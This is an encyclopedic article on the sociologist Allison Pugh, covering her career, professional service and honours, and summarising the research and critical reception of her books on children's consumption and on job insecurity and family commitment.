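# Allison Pugh: her career in sociology and her path to the study of AI and care

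## Career, professional service and honors

Allison J. Pugh is an American sociologist and a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. She studies how economic change affects close relationships between parents and children, between partners, and between people who teach, heal or counsel and the people they serve. *Allison Pugh*, the faculty profile from her previous post at the University of Virginia, describes her subject as "collisions of economic life and intimacy". According to *Allison Pugh, Ph.D*, a Family Action Network speaker biography, she asks how people find connection, meaning and dignity at home and at work, and how job insecurity, commodification (the spread of buying and selling into new parts of life) and automation make that harder.

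Pugh has written three research books. *Longing and Belonging* (2009) is about children's possessions, and *The Tumbleweed Society* (2015) is about insecure jobs. *The Last Human Job* (2024) is about efforts to standardize and automate what she calls connective labor, work in which one person sees and understands another, and the other feels seen. She came to the study of artificial intelligence late, through her research for this book.

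### Early jobs and the Berkeley years

Before her academic career, Pugh worked as a reporter and a diplomat. She earned an A.B. in government at Harvard in 1988, reported for the Associated Press in Boston from 1989 to 1990, and served as a Foreign Service officer in the US Department of State from 1991 to 1994. Her 2022 curriculum vitae lists both jobs on the last of its 25 pages, below everything scholarly. Still, reporters and diplomats, like sociologists who work by interview, question strangers and write up the answers.

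Pugh studied sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, where she earned an MA in 1998 and a PhD in 2006. There she joined the Center for Working Families, which studied how paid work and family life affect each other. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the center, and its researchers met in weekly colloquia. In *Class Contingencies in Networks of Care for School-Aged Children*, Hansen (2001) credited the colloquia with helping to develop Hansen's early analysis. That paper was number 27 in the center's working paper series, which circulated unfinished research for comment. Pugh edited the series from 1999 to 2001. A year later she was a predoctoral fellow at the center, and she wrote number 39 in the series.

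Barrie Thorne was one of the two senior sociologists who mattered most in this setting. Thorne studied gender and childhood, and treated children as people with a point of view on the adult world. Thorne's chapter in *Working Families* (University of California Press), for example, looks at pick-up time at an elementary school "from the Vantage Points of Children". Thorne and Catherine Cooper held a MacArthur Foundation grant for the California Childhoods Project, and Pugh was one of the researchers at its Oakland site. Pugh kept working on the idea, and in 2014 she published an article in *Theory and Society* on what social theory loses when it ignores childhood.

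The other was Arlie Hochschild, who gave sociology the concept of emotional labor, managing one's feelings as part of a paid job. In *Arlie Russell Hochschild*, an oral history for the American Philosophical Society (Doel, 2024), she traced her ideas partly to her mother, a diplomat's wife who put hundreds of guests a year at ease with a cheerfulness that her daughter could see through. She also traced them partly to a book that angered her as a student, A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*. Ayer argued that statements have meaning only if observation can verify them or they are true by logic alone, and that talk of ethics and feeling amounts to "boo" or "hurrah". Hochschild took this as a dismissal of her mother's working life, and she came to see much of what she absorbed in graduate school as a long reply to Ayer.

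Hochschild needed a theory of emotion for her reply, and she thought the existing ones left something out. As she read them, Freud and Darwin took emotions to be more or less fixed by nature, while Erving Goffman and other students of face-to-face interaction looked at how people adjust their expression of emotion to suit the occasion, which is surface acting. Hochschild added deep acting, in which people work on the feeling itself to bring it closer to what they think they ought to feel. She used the term "feeling rules" for people's ideas of what they ought to feel. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), she applied this theory to flight attendants, whose work requires them to be "nicer than natural", and, at the other extreme, bill collectors, who must be prepared to seem harsher than they are. Other sociologists doubted that anyone could document such a thing. Hochschild told Doel that the doubt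 ended with a visit to a stewardess training center in Atlanta, where people already talked about "holding in" anger in one place and "letting it out" in another.

Hochschild also wrote about care as undervalued work, done mostly by women, that richer households pass down to poorer ones. For example, a mother in California goes out to work and hires a nanny from the Philippines, whose own children stay behind with a relative. Pugh's work is clearly related, but Hochschild focused mostly on the strain that producing feelings on demand puts on workers, while Pugh became more interested in what the worker and the other person create together.

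Hochschild supervised Pugh's dissertation. Fetterolf names Hochschild as the doctoral advisor in *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together*, an interview with Pugh for the magazine *Public Books*. *Allison J. Pugh, Ph.D*, an entry in Neurotree, a user-maintained database of academic lineages, also lists Hochschild as the advisor and gives the dissertation's title as *The Economy of Dignity: Children, Consumption, and Inequality*. Economy of dignity is Pugh's term for the shared system by which children decide what earns someone the right to take part among them, and the research behind it became her first book. She told Fetterolf that she had loved that project, but that *The Last Human Job* was "the dissertation I should have written".

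### Ethnography and the in-depth interview

Pugh uses two methods, ethnography and in-depth interviews. Ethnographers observe people in their own settings over a long period, and usually interview them too. An in-depth interview is a long, open-ended conversation that the researcher analyzes for feeling and contradiction as well as facts. Pugh can't count answers from thousands of people, as she could with a survey, but she can see how a person arrives at an answer and how they feel about it.

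In her working paper *From “Compensation” to “Childhood Wonder”*, Pugh (2002) used interviews and observation to study why parents buy things for their children. She interviewed seven white, middle-class mothers in the San Francisco Bay Area, four married and three divorced, and went along on shopping trips. She wrote that interviews are best at bringing out how people imagine and talk about their daily lives, while observation can support or challenge what they report about themselves. In a shop, she could watch a parent weigh a child's wish against the price and see priorities that might never come up in conversation.

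Pugh analyzed her material using grounded theory, in which the researcher builds an explanation up from the data. She picked out themes in what the mothers said and did, gathered instances of each into memos, and kept checking the emerging story with her informants. Seven mothers in one region cannot represent American parents in general, and Pugh offered the results as preliminary. Even so small a sample can show that a purchase carries meanings other than status. Pugh claimed that most of the spending she had come across looked like a message about care within the family, and very little of it like display for the neighbors.

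In 2013, Pugh published "What Good Are Interviews for Thinking About Culture?" in the *American Journal of Cultural Sociology*, defending interviews against critics who objected that people misremember, flatter themselves, and say one thing but do another. She also wrote it because she taught qualitative methods and had found nothing for her syllabus that treated interviewing as interpretation. She told Fetterolf she felt that others were mischaracterizing the interview as a mere exchange of information. To her it is an emotional encounter in which both people bring their baggage, and it works only if the person answering feels seen. In her view, when someone's words and feelings conflict, the interviewer learns something about the culture that person lives in. The sociologist Stephen Vaisey published a comment on the article, and Pugh replied to it in 2014. That August, she spoke on a panel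 at the discipline's annual meeting that compared the value of interviews with that of participant observation, in which researchers join in the life they study.

Her defense of interviewing is strong for questions about what something means to people but weaker for questions about what they do. If a father says he is home for dinner most nights, a sensitive interviewer may learn a great deal about why that matters to him but still have only his word that he is home. Pugh's shopping trips in 2002 suggest that she knew about this limit long before the dispute began.

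While writing the article, Pugh began to wonder which other jobs, like interviewing, depend on seeing another person and reflecting back what one sees. She told Fetterolf that this question led to her third book.

### Virginia and Johns Hopkins

Pugh held a fellowship at the University of Virginia in 2006–2007 and became an assistant professor of sociology there in 2007. She became an associate professor in 2013 and a full professor in 2017. From 2020 she also chaired the Department of Women, Gender and Sexuality. She taught undergraduate courses close to her research, on the sociology of emotions, on care and the market, and on the ethics of insecurity. In 2009 she founded an ethnography workshop in the sociology department, and in 2012 a monthly field methods workshop for faculty and advanced graduate students from across the university. By 2022 she had been the main supervisor of eleven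 doctoral students, seven of whom had finished. One of the seven, Sarah Mosseri, wrote her dissertation on trust at work and then co-wrote a 2023 article with Pugh on how ethnographers can build trust in their findings.

Pugh moved to Johns Hopkins in 2024. Virginia still listed her among its professors in June of that year, and by November NYU was introducing her as a professor of sociology at Johns Hopkins. The Sociological Research Association's *SRA New Members 2024* (2024) also places her there. The Family Action Network says she taught at Virginia for 17 years before the new position, which fits the 2024 date.

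### Offices in the American Sociological Association

Pugh has chaired three specialist sections of the American Sociological Association (ASA), the discipline's main US body: children and youth in 2014–2015, sex and gender in 2015–2016, and culture in 2019–2020. Sections elect their own officers, organize sessions at the annual meeting and give their own awards. Leading one is a three-year commitment, with a year each as chair-elect, chair and past chair. Pugh's first two commitments overlapped, and during the overlap she was also chief operating officer of the culture section.

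Pugh's year as culture chair overlapped with the pandemic. In-person meetings were canceled, so the sections could not spend their reception money. Pugh helped organize all of them to give it to the Minority Fellowship Program, which supports graduate students from under-represented groups. In her candidate's statement for the American Sociological Association's *Meet the Candidates for 2023 ASA Elections* (2023), she said she was prouder of this than of anything else in her history with the association.

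She was running for vice president against Vincent Roscigno of Ohio State University. If elected, she wrote, she would direct resources toward under-represented populations, bring the association's scattered communities together through more collaboration between sections, and promote sociology's public relevance. She wanted the ASA to do more to highlight what sociologists have to say on current issues, and to work for members in teaching and applied jobs as well as researchers. Roscigno's statement promised a similar breadth, but her emphasis on the sections and on public issues was more distinctive, and she had a record on both. Besides the reception money, she had spent three years on the committee that selects the winner of the ASA's award for public understanding of sociology, one as its chair.

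When the American Sociological Association announced that Pugh had won the election, she recalled her first annual meeting as a graduate student. Barrie Thorne had joined her at a roundtable, and people crowded the table hoping to hear Thorne. Pugh said she had not missed a meeting since, and that in office she looked forward to helping create more of the energy that comes when scholars "get together face to face". The remark also reflected her research, as she was then working on a book about what people give each other in person.

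Pugh was vice president of the ASA in 2024–2025, when Adia Harvey Wingfield of Washington University in St. Louis was president. The vice president serves a year as vice president-elect and then a year in office, and sits on the Council, the ASA's governing body.

Much of her other service has been reviewing other people's work. She became an associate editor of the *American Journal of Cultural Sociology* in 2019 and sat on the National Science Foundation's senior review panel for sociology in 2020 and 2021. In the summer of 2021 she also reviewed proposals for the foundation's program on the future of work at the "human-technology frontier".

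### Fellowships and the Guggenheim

For a scholar who spends years on interviews, the main benefit of a fellowship is time away from teaching. Pugh was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Sydney's center for the study of the United States in 2010–2011 and a visiting professor of gender studies in Bochum, Germany, in the early summer of 2013. In 2016–2017 she held two fellowships at once. One was from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly associations that funds research in the humanities and related social sciences. The other was at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, where scholars from different fields spend a year on their own projects. In 2019–2020 she was a Berggruen fellow at the University of Southern California, in a program with the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles research institute.

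Pugh turned toward technology during these years, and the titles of her talks date the change fairly closely. In January 2017 she spoke in New York on "The Rationalization of Relational Work". Rationalization means making work uniform, measurable and efficient through scripts, metrics and technology, so the title is not limited to machines. That April she gave a talk at Microsoft Research on relational work and technology. By March 2018 she was speaking at the New School on "The Automation of Connective Labor: On Shame, Inequality and AI".

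Pugh has received most of the recognition for her work as a whole, rather than for single books, since moving to Johns Hopkins. The Sociological Research Association, an honorary society, admitted her in 2024, and NYU mentions a recent mid-career award in childhood studies. In April 2026 she received a Guggenheim Fellowship. The John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation awards these fellowships to scholars, scientists and artists for past achievement and future promise, with a stipend to pursue their work under "the freest possible conditions". According to *Four UChicago scholars receive 2026 Guggenheim Fellowships* (UChicago News, 2026), the foundation chose 223 people from nearly 5,000 applicants. Pugh was one of 17 past ACLS fellows in that class (ACLS, 2026).

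## Why children want things: Longing and Belonging

Pugh's first book starts from a mismatch between what parents told her and what she saw in their homes. About a decade later, the host of the podcast Your Parenting Mojo read out the book's description of it from the preface while interviewing Pugh for the episode *The impact of consumerism on children*. Most upper-income parents said they bought little for their children, because they had the right values. Low-income parents tried to persuade her that they bought quite a lot, because they were not "in trouble". Yet children's bedrooms in both groups held many of the same things, such as a Nintendo or Sony game system, collectible cards and Hello Kitty pencils.

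Virginia Magazine's *Material World* (2008) put spending on and by children in the United States at an estimated $670 billion, and advertising aimed at them at another $17 billion. Spending by well-off families is easy to understand, but it was harder to explain why families who struggled to pay the rent also bought things for their children when they had good reason to refuse.

### Advertising, status and indulgence

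The most obvious explanation is advertising. Companies spend billions on ads aimed at children, presumably because they think the ads work, and psychologists have found in experiments that children want a product more after seeing an ad for it. Much of the earlier sociology, such as Juliet Schor's *Born to Buy* (2004), concentrated on marketing for this reason.

Another explanation, which goes back to Thorstein Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), is that people buy things to display their rank. In a 2002 working paper, Pugh treated this as the main rival to her own view and cited Schor's observation that parents are most conscious of keeping up with the neighbors when they buy for their children. One mother told Schor that she wouldn't mind if her child wore K-Mart clothes while others wore OshKosh, but immediately let her know that her child did not wear K-Mart.

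Others blame parents for being unable to say no, or children for being greedier than earlier generations. When the families are poor, critics also call their spending irrational. Pugh noticed that people who talk this way are usually talking about other parents.

*Longing and Belonging* ranks the wish to join the conversation at school above both advertising and status as a source of children's desires. Pugh didn't dispute that advertising works. Her own three young children were growing up without a television at the time and picked up consumer culture at school anyway, so she assumed that every child sees advertising and asked what children do with it next. That was a sensible choice, but with no unexposed children to compare, she could not measure how much of the wanting comes from ads. Her fieldwork is good evidence that the wish to join the conversation is powerful, but much weaker evidence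 for ranking it above advertising.

Pugh had also studied toy marketing, in a 2001 working paper, *When Is a Doll More Than a Doll*, and a 2005 article for *Gender & Society*. The article examined more than 3,500 toys in 11 catalogs from the 2000–2001 holiday season. She argued that the catalogs offered working mothers a "cultural deal", in which a toy could provide the attention expected of a good mother when she wasn't there. The Wilson Quarterly's *Toy Stories* describes one example, a Winnie-the-Pooh bear that "reads" to a child whose mother has no time to. Most of the pictures showed a child playing alone, and fathers appeared mainly as role models or playmates. The catalogs also emphasized skills over fun, and caring for others was not among those skills.

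Catalogs show what sellers think will appeal to mothers, which may differ from what mothers think. *Toy Stories: Mothers and the Meanings of Toys*, a study based on interviews with eleven mothers, supports this. The mothers liked toys that took little of their own time, but they did not use toys as a complete substitute for themselves. Learning what things mean to the people who buy and use them requires spending time with those people.

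### Three sites in Oakland

Pugh spent three years doing fieldwork in Oakland, California, where she lived. She observed children at an after-school program for low-income families, an affluent public school and an affluent private school, which she calls Sojourner Truth, Oceanview and Arrowhead in the book. The children were between 5 and 9 years old, according to the University of Virginia's *Why Parents Can't Resist Buying Their Children the Hottest Gifts*. Pugh tied their shoelaces, jumped rope and listened to stories with them, and then interviewed their parents about raising children and spending money.

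Many studies of inequality look only at the poor. Pugh included wealthy families too, because she wanted to avoid treating the poor as exotic. This also let her see which habits were specific to poverty and which were common in American childhood.

Pugh's background gave her easier access to some families than to others. MacLeod recounts in *Ethnography from Within* that the people she studied saw a white, middle-class graduate student who was also a mother. The two affluent schools were used to researchers and let her in quickly, and some parents there said the interview was like talking to a friend. Sojourner Truth was less responsive, and families there hesitated to take part and found her distant. She spent the full three years at that school and less time at the other two. Pugh wrote that she did not feel fully at home in either world, because one of her grandfathers was an immigrant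 and the other belonged to a country club. MacLeod sees this family history as an attempt to justify calling herself an insider, and concludes that she was still an outsider to the low-income families, though she eventually won enough trust to gather rich material.

### How a Game Boy becomes a need

Pugh repeatedly saw that when one child mentioned having a Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld game console, another would say, "I have one too", and so would the next. She told Your Parenting Mojo that this surprised her, because popular culture and earlier research had led her to expect the second child to try to top the first, or to sneer. Some children did, but matching was much more common.

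With a few such remarks, the children have made the Game Boy something to talk about, and a child who owns one can easily join in. In this economy of dignity, the currency is whatever objects and experiences the children currently agree on. Pugh later tied this sense of dignity to the economist Amartya Sen, quoting his phrase "absolute capacity to take part in the life of the community" in *The Social Meanings of Dignity at Work* (Pugh, 2012).

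She adapted the idea from Arlie Hochschild's "economy of gratitude" between spouses. Whether a husband's turn at the laundry counts as a gift depends on what the couple think he owed. Similarly, how much a toy matters among children depends on what the group thinks of it.

Children who had no Game Boy had to find ways to make up for it. Pugh called these efforts facework, after Erving Goffman's writing on how people save face. Some children borrowed, some lied, and others studied. Pugh (2009), in *Thinking about Consumption in a Recession*, describes a boy who worked so hard at memorizing Game Boy lore that his gaming magazine fell to shreds. This let him take part in conversations about the Game Boy without owning one.

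Children also took the problem home, and by then a mild wish had become urgent. Parents who had banned a toy often bought it once they heard that everyone else at school had one. They responded so quickly that Pugh suspected many were reacting to memories of being left out themselves.

To explain why a group of seven-year-olds has such power, Pugh drew on the sociologist Randall Collins, who argued that small groups that meet often and rarely change members develop strong ties and firm agreement about what matters. She added that being different is riskier in such groups. American children spend many hours in groups like this, at day care, in after-school programs and at camp.

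The objects themselves hardly matter, since Pugh also saw children build the same kind of system around painted rocks and little puff balls made from string. In *Allison J. Pugh's Longing and Belonging*, Corsaro (2010) raised a worry about studying fads that change from week to week. He thought that Game Boys and Magic cards probably mattered much less to children by the time he was writing, but that Pugh's theory "may indeed be timeless". If children can do this with rocks, the theory should outlast any particular toy. It also means that belonging doesn't require buying things. In Pugh's view, the real trouble begins when belonging depends on expensive goods and parents with little money have to pay for them.

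### Restraint for the rich, provision for the poor

Children at all three sites wanted to belong in much the same way, but their parents were trying to prove different things. Affluent parents worried about seeming materialistic, and often had a neighbor or sister in mind who bought far too much. They would point to something they had refused to buy, a practice Pugh called symbolic deprivation. One family took their son to Australia for the summer but would not get him the Game Boy that the other boys at his school had. Johnston (2009), in *Allison Pugh, Longing and Belonging*, a review for the *Canadian Journal of Sociology*, lists some of what affluent families did pay for, including $100 American Girl dolls, $500 birthday parties and horseback riding. Allowances and limits on television helped these parents feel restrained while they kept spending.

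Low-income parents had a different cautionary tale, about the parent down the street who could not provide. Pugh realized that her starting question, how families should handle the commercialization of childhood, was a middle-class concern that these parents did not share. They told her proudly how much their children had, but she would then find very little in the children's bedrooms. Some children lacked the blocks or bikes that middle-class families consider basic, but had one or two of the things that children talked about at school, such as a game console. Pugh called this symbolic indulgence. The parents planned carefully for it, buying Christmas gifts months in advance, and sometimes put it ahead of rent, creditors or even food. In her 2002 paper, Pugh cites an extreme case from Kathryn Edin and Laura Lein's study *Making Ends Meet* (1997), in which a mother ate one meal a day for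 a month to afford $50 sneakers for her son.

Interviews are weak evidence for this contrast. A poor parent talking to a middle-class stranger has a reason to insist that the children have plenty, and a rich parent has a reason to sound restrained in front of someone writing about consumerism. Pugh's case rests on the children's bedrooms, which neither parent could rearrange to match what they said. Poor children had less in their rooms than their parents' accounts suggested, and rich children had more.

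Pugh had partly explained the low-income pattern in "Windfall Childrearing", a 2004 article in the *Journal of Consumer Culture*. Poor families have too little money and little control over when it comes. Money from a seasonal job at Walmart, a relative's gift or a government check arrives all at once and may not come again. A family can buy a game console with one such payment, but piano lessons have to be paid for every week. A purchase that looks reckless to someone with a salary can therefore be a reasonable use of a windfall.

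Later research on windfalls fits this reasonably well, although none of it was designed to test Pugh's argument. The Society Pages summarizes interviews with 115 working parents about the Earned Income Tax Credit, a refund for low-paid workers. Parents spent some of the money on bills and some on treats for their children, such as new shoes or cartoon-themed things for the bedroom. Washington State University's *Low-income parents receiving universal payments spent more on kids* reports on the dividend that Alaska pays every resident from its oil revenues. The sociologist Mariana Amorim found that low- and middle-income parents spent more on their children when they received the dividend, while high-income parents hardly changed their spending. In a cash-transfer study, OpenResearch found that spending on children rose by an average of $32 a month, with the largest increases for clothes and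 shoes. But Pugh's argument depends on whether a child simply needed shoes or needed the right ones to fit in, and spending records don't show this.

The gap between rich and poor was widest in what Pugh called pathway consumption, what parents buy to improve a child's future. Parents of one affluent kindergarten class organized private tutoring together. A low-income single mother scraped together $1,000 for a mail-order scholarship search service, which she believed would take care of her daughter's college education. Affluent parents also spent heavily on whatever made their child distinctive, although the children were more interested in fitting in. Few poor families could afford this "luxury of difference".

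### Awards, objections and replies

In 2010, *Longing and Belonging* won the William J. Goode Book Award from the ASA's family section and the Distinguished Contribution Award from its section on children and youth. It also received an honorable mention for the culture section's Mary Douglas Prize and was a finalist for the C. Wright Mills Award of the Society for the Study of Social Problems. In 2006, an earlier paper by Pugh on low-income children and the economy of dignity had won the graduate student prize of that society's poverty, class and inequality division. *Contemporary Sociology* later included the book in an essay on 12 influential books about the family since 2000.

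Johnston admired the book, especially the storytelling, but called its neglect of status a "puzzling omission". In her reading, Pugh's own examples often show children and parents buying things to stand out and be better than others, and Pugh herself writes of a "commodity arms race". Johnston also questioned how Pugh handled cultural capital, Pierre Bourdieu's term for the tastes and knowledge that mark people as upper class. Pugh had found that cultural capital predicted poorly what children wanted. Affluent parents had class-bound tastes, and some told her they drew the line at a mullet haircut, but their children wanted the same cheap, branded, televised things as everyone else. The children wanted to seem a little older, to know popular culture and to look cared for. Johnston replied that knowing popular culture may be children's own form of cultural capital, and that they may develop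 a taste for rare things as they grow up.

Pugh held to her view in the later interview, saying that over three years she had heard far more "I have one too" than talk of who was better. That is evidence for her view, but it doesn't settle the matter. A group that welcomes everyone with a Game Boy also ranks them above those without one, even if nobody says an unkind word. Children may also boast less cruelly when an adult is sitting with them. The children were also young. The mothers in Edin and Lein's study who bought expensive sneakers were often buying for teenage boys, who may well compete harder for status than seven-year-olds.

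Three sites in one city cannot show how common any of this is in the country as a whole, and Johnston points out that Oakland is very unequal even by American standards. Pugh told Your Parenting Mojo that reaching the parents through their children's classrooms may also have made them talk more about fitting in. The mothers in her 2002 working paper had talked more about other motives, such as making up for a divorce or delighting a child.

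The best support from elsewhere comes from Britain, where Hamilton interviewed 30 low-income families for *Low-income Families and Coping through Brands* and found that they, too, made sure their children had the "right" brands, to protect them from stigma. Ethos Books' *Needs, Wants, Dignity* describes low-income parents in Singapore who want to give their children fidget spinners, slime and soccer boots, but it is weaker support because the author starts from Pugh's idea.

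Pugh wrote that children have profound fears of being different, but she has also said that parents worry more than they need to, because children who lack the right thing mostly manage well. These can both be true, since parents hear the plea at home but don't see the child talk his way through lunch the next day. Pugh did not conclude that parents should always refuse. She had met a refugee family who saw no reason to buy even a Halloween costume, and she thought their children had a hard time making up for it in class, though she wondered whether she thought so only because she was American and middle-class.

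Pugh's remedies are mostly collective. Parents who agree on a limit for party gifts change what is normal for everyone, whereas a parent who says no alone makes one child different. School uniforms can do the same for clothes as shared limits do for gifts. She also wanted adults to make it safer to be different, partly by having more varied friendships, and she found that children responded when schools made a serious effort to teach tolerance. During the 2009 recession, she predicted that parents who had to cut back would turn to symbolic indulgence, and that heavy spending would return unless someone dealt with the fear of being different. Some years later, the University of Virginia reported that the spending had not let up, even during the recession.

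## Living with insecure work: The Tumbleweed Society

In her second book, *The Tumbleweed Society* (2015), Pugh turned from what parents buy to what people think they owe each other. She asks whether people who learn to expect little loyalty from an employer also come to expect less at home. Someone who has lost three jobs may decide that they can rely on nobody and hold back from a partner too, or they may lean harder on the family as the one place where promises still count. Most earlier research on job insecurity had looked at productivity, morale and health, so the question was fairly open.

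### Eighty parents

Pugh and a graduate student interviewed 80 mothers and fathers in the eastern United States, most of them around Richmond, Virginia. In *Parenting in an Insecure Age*, Pugh (2018) describes choosing them from four groups, with 12 people belonging to more than one. Thirty-one were lower-middle-class people who had been through layoffs, in jobs ranging from retail to low-level technical work. Twenty-eight had jobs with a reputation for stability, such as policing, firefighting and public school teaching. Twenty were fairly affluent people who had moved because an employer relocated them or their spouse, and 13 had moved to find work.

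Pugh found her 80 interviewees mostly through places where parents of teenagers gather, such as high school parent-teacher organizations, homeschooling websites and an online group called "Richmond Moms". She also put up flyers in libraries, churches and orthodontists' offices. Sixty-three of the interviewees were women and 70 were white. Most of the women had some college education, which Pugh chose because it matched the profile of most employed American women. The interviews averaged two and a half hours. Each included a "commitment history", with questions such as when the person had decided to stop seeing someone or had tried to talk a child out of quitting a team.

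A sample like this can't show how common an attitude is. Its value is in comparing groups, but the groups differ in more than job security. The relocated families were richer, and people who become firefighters may care more than most about loyalty to begin with.

### The one-way honor system

Pugh's main example is Beth Mendel, whose story appears in Salon's *Your job will never love you* (2015), an excerpt from the book. Beth gave up a successful career in design when her husband's company moved him from New York to Virginia. They sold their apartment and put four children into new schools, and her parents moved with them. Her husband's job was to shrink the Virginia operation. Once he had done so, a few months later, the company called him to headquarters and fired him. He fell into a depression and eventually found work at much lower pay. Beth went back to work and became a human resources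 manager.

Beth called all this "horrible" but also shrugged it off with phrases like "What are you going to do?" She took her own conduct more seriously. She described herself as a very loyal employee, said a job was "in my heart, it's in my gut", and thought she had sometimes stayed at a company too long. Pugh calls this the one-way honor system, in which workers hold themselves to loyalty and hard work while expecting little from employers.

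When asked what employers owe, most of the insecure workers mentioned pay, respect and perhaps some appreciation. Pugh thought low-paid workers might ask for more, since they had the most to gain from protection, but most of them took the employer's side too. Phyllis, a single mother who had lost a string of low-paying jobs, said an employer owes "absolutely nothing" extra to a good worker with a family emergency. Yet three-quarters of the people in the study described themselves in terms such as "workaholic" or "passionate", and some claimed to give 150 or even 200 percent.

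This is puzzling, because workers have good reason to withdraw from a bargain their employer has abandoned. Fear explains part of it, since workers who expect layoffs may work harder to survive them. Pugh's other explanation is that people judged employers and themselves by different standards. They saw the employer's duty as part of an old social contract that everyone knew had lapsed, but considered their own duty a matter of character, like not lying or stealing. By that standard, giving less to a disloyal firm would make them worse people. Becca, a rescue-squad dispatcher who had pulled her family out of poverty, told her children that they could muck out stables for life as long as they did their best.

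Pugh also pointed to working hours. Americans and Europeans worked about the same hours in the late 1970s, but by the time of the book Americans were working four more weeks a year than the British and eleven more than the Germans. The comparison only weakly supports her explanation, because these countries also differ in their unions and holiday laws.

The stable workers are better evidence. *What Do Employers Owe Their Workers?*, a review of the book from the Institute for Family Studies, describes Ed, a firefighter who called employment "a two-way street" and thought a decent employer should offer security if at all possible. Stable workers talked like this whether they were working class or upper middle class, so income alone does not explain the difference. Some insecure workers didn't fit the pattern either, because they promised excellent work but did not promise to stay.

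### Anger, and where it goes

Pugh had tried out part of this argument in a 2012 essay on dignity at work. She applied her economy of dignity to adults and asked what a person has to say and feel to count as a full member of a workplace. In an insecure workplace, she argued, people have to express and feel a knowing acceptance that layoffs happen. This differs from the usual view that dignity at work comes from skill, such as a carpenter's pride in a cabinet.

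People who have lost their jobs have to deal with their anger. Martha, a former marketing executive, believed her boss had let her go to give the job to a woman he was having an affair with. When interviewed, she was getting by on part-time service work. Still, she said of her old company, "that's okay, they didn't care", because it was there to make money. Gary, a tradesman, had given up his own successful business to join a construction firm, hoping to create opportunities for his son. The firm then laid off all its managers. He partly blamed the company's finances, but he blamed himself far more for having trusted it, and said he had cried at night.

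Pugh compares expectations to a sieve. People may feel many things, but they mainly express the feelings that fit what they think they had a right to expect. A worker who never expected loyalty may be sad about a layoff but can hardly call it betrayal. In an interview with the Social Trends Institute, Pugh added that the feelings people don't express have to come out some other way.

At home, many of the same people expected a great deal. They drew a sharp line, which Pugh calls a moral wall, between cool calculation at work and unconditional care in the family. They insisted on the difference even when paid work filled their evenings or the workplace felt like a family. But the wall makes failures at home matter more. When a partner fell short of these high expectations, people did talk of betrayal, and most then looked for ways to reduce what they owed others in private life, which is nearly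 the reverse of the one-way honor system.

Not everyone built a wall between work and home. Fiona, a technical worker who had stopped counting her jobs at eleven, said she was committed to a partner "as long as it's good". The book has no single answer to its opening question, since insecure work went with lower expectations at home for some people and higher ones for others.

Class and gender strongly affected how people experienced insecurity. Well-paid professionals could treat it as an opportunity, since rival firms might poach them and their own employers might pay them more to stay. For lower-paid workers, it mostly meant anxiety. Women were still responsible for most of the care at home, and job losses increased the need for it. In Pugh's account, low-income women responded by taking on too much or by pulling back, while low-income men blamed themselves when they lost jobs and other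 people when they lost relationships. After a betrayal at home, men tended to be angry that they hadn't received what they thought they deserved, while women more often sounded triumphant at having escaped an obligation. Many of the workers with stable jobs, rich or not, had long marriages.

### Raising flexible children

In 2016 Pugh edited *Beyond the Cubicle*, a collection on how job insecurity affects intimate life and people's sense of themselves. In a 2018 article, she returned to the 80 interviews to ask how parents were preparing their children for an insecure world. Most of the mothers felt that jobs and husbands might not last, but that they owed their children everything.

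Yet these parents taught their children to hold back from other people. Almost all wanted a "flexible" child who could handle change and didn't depend too much on anyone. They mostly talked about commitment to schoolwork, sports or principles, and seldom to people. Vicky, whose family had moved six times in nine years, taught her son to make at least three friends in each new place so that he would not become attached to just one.

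Parents' reasons for valuing flexibility varied by class. Affluent parents saw it as a way to seize opportunities. Anita, who had brought up four children around the world, thought this was worthwhile even though the children couldn't name their cousins. Parents who had lost jobs saw flexibility as protection. Clark, who had been through several layoffs, urged his daughter to master the violin so that she could fall back on giving lessons. Mothers whose relationships had ended often also warned their daughters not to count on a man to support them.

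Pugh asks whether such parents are protecting their children or just lowering their expectations. Her interviews can't answer that, because she interviewed the parents and did not follow the children into adulthood. *Working Class Growing Pains*, published in Contexts, offers a hint from separate interviews with working-class young adults. They expected little loyalty at work, were wary of romantic commitment, and had concluded that they could depend only on themselves. But they may have learned this from their own experience of work and love rather than from their parents.

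### Cause, collective power and the size of the change

A reviewer for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage, accepted much of Pugh's description but objected to her account of cause and effect. Pugh suggested that stable jobs teach people to compromise, which helps their marriages last. But people who already compromise easily may keep both jobs and spouses for that reason. Pugh acknowledged that she could not know which came first, though she leaned toward work. The reviewer found this frustrating, partly because several interviewees explained their own lives differently. The reviewer also suggested that betrayals in childhood might make people less willing to compromise anywhere. Pugh interviewed each person only once, about the past, so her contrast between stable and insecure workers is evidence of a link but cannot rule out these other explanations.

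In *Human Tumbleweeds, Insecurity Culture, and the American Working Class*, the labor scholar Jack Metzgar says that both the winners and the losers in Pugh's book lack a sense of collective efficacy, the belief that people can change things by acting together. Unions, churches and ethnic lodges once provided it, as did a more generous welfare state. The winners can mostly manage without it, but the far more numerous losers seem unaware that it is even possible. He is convinced by Pugh's argument that the losers' heroic efforts to cope alone make collective action less likely.

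Pugh had made a related point in 2012, when she wrote that workers who talk themselves out of anger protect their employers and give up a resource for social change. But she and Metzgar emphasize different obstacles. If muted anger is the main problem, workers who stay angry should be more likely to organize. Clark stayed angry and could not give up his father's idea of a job for life, but Pugh found him isolated and, in his own word, "lost". His case alone proves little, but it fits Metzgar's view that anger is not much use without an organization to join.

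A more basic question is whether jobs have become as insecure as the book assumes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American employee had been with the same employer for 4.4 years in 1983, 4.6 years in 2014 and 3.9 years in 2024. Tenure therefore did not fall overall in the three decades before the book came out, though it has since. Pugh answers that the average hides two opposite trends. Women's tenure rose as they became more attached to paid work, while men's fell, particularly in the private sector. Tenure is also an ambiguous measure of insecurity, since it falls both when firms lay people off and when workers leave for better jobs.

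Surveys of how secure people feel are harder to reconcile with the book. In *Subjective Job Insecurity and the Rise of the Precariat*, the economists Alan Manning and Graham Mazeine found that workers' sense of job insecurity rose and fell with unemployment but showed no clear upward trend in the United States, Britain or Germany over the three decades before the pandemic.

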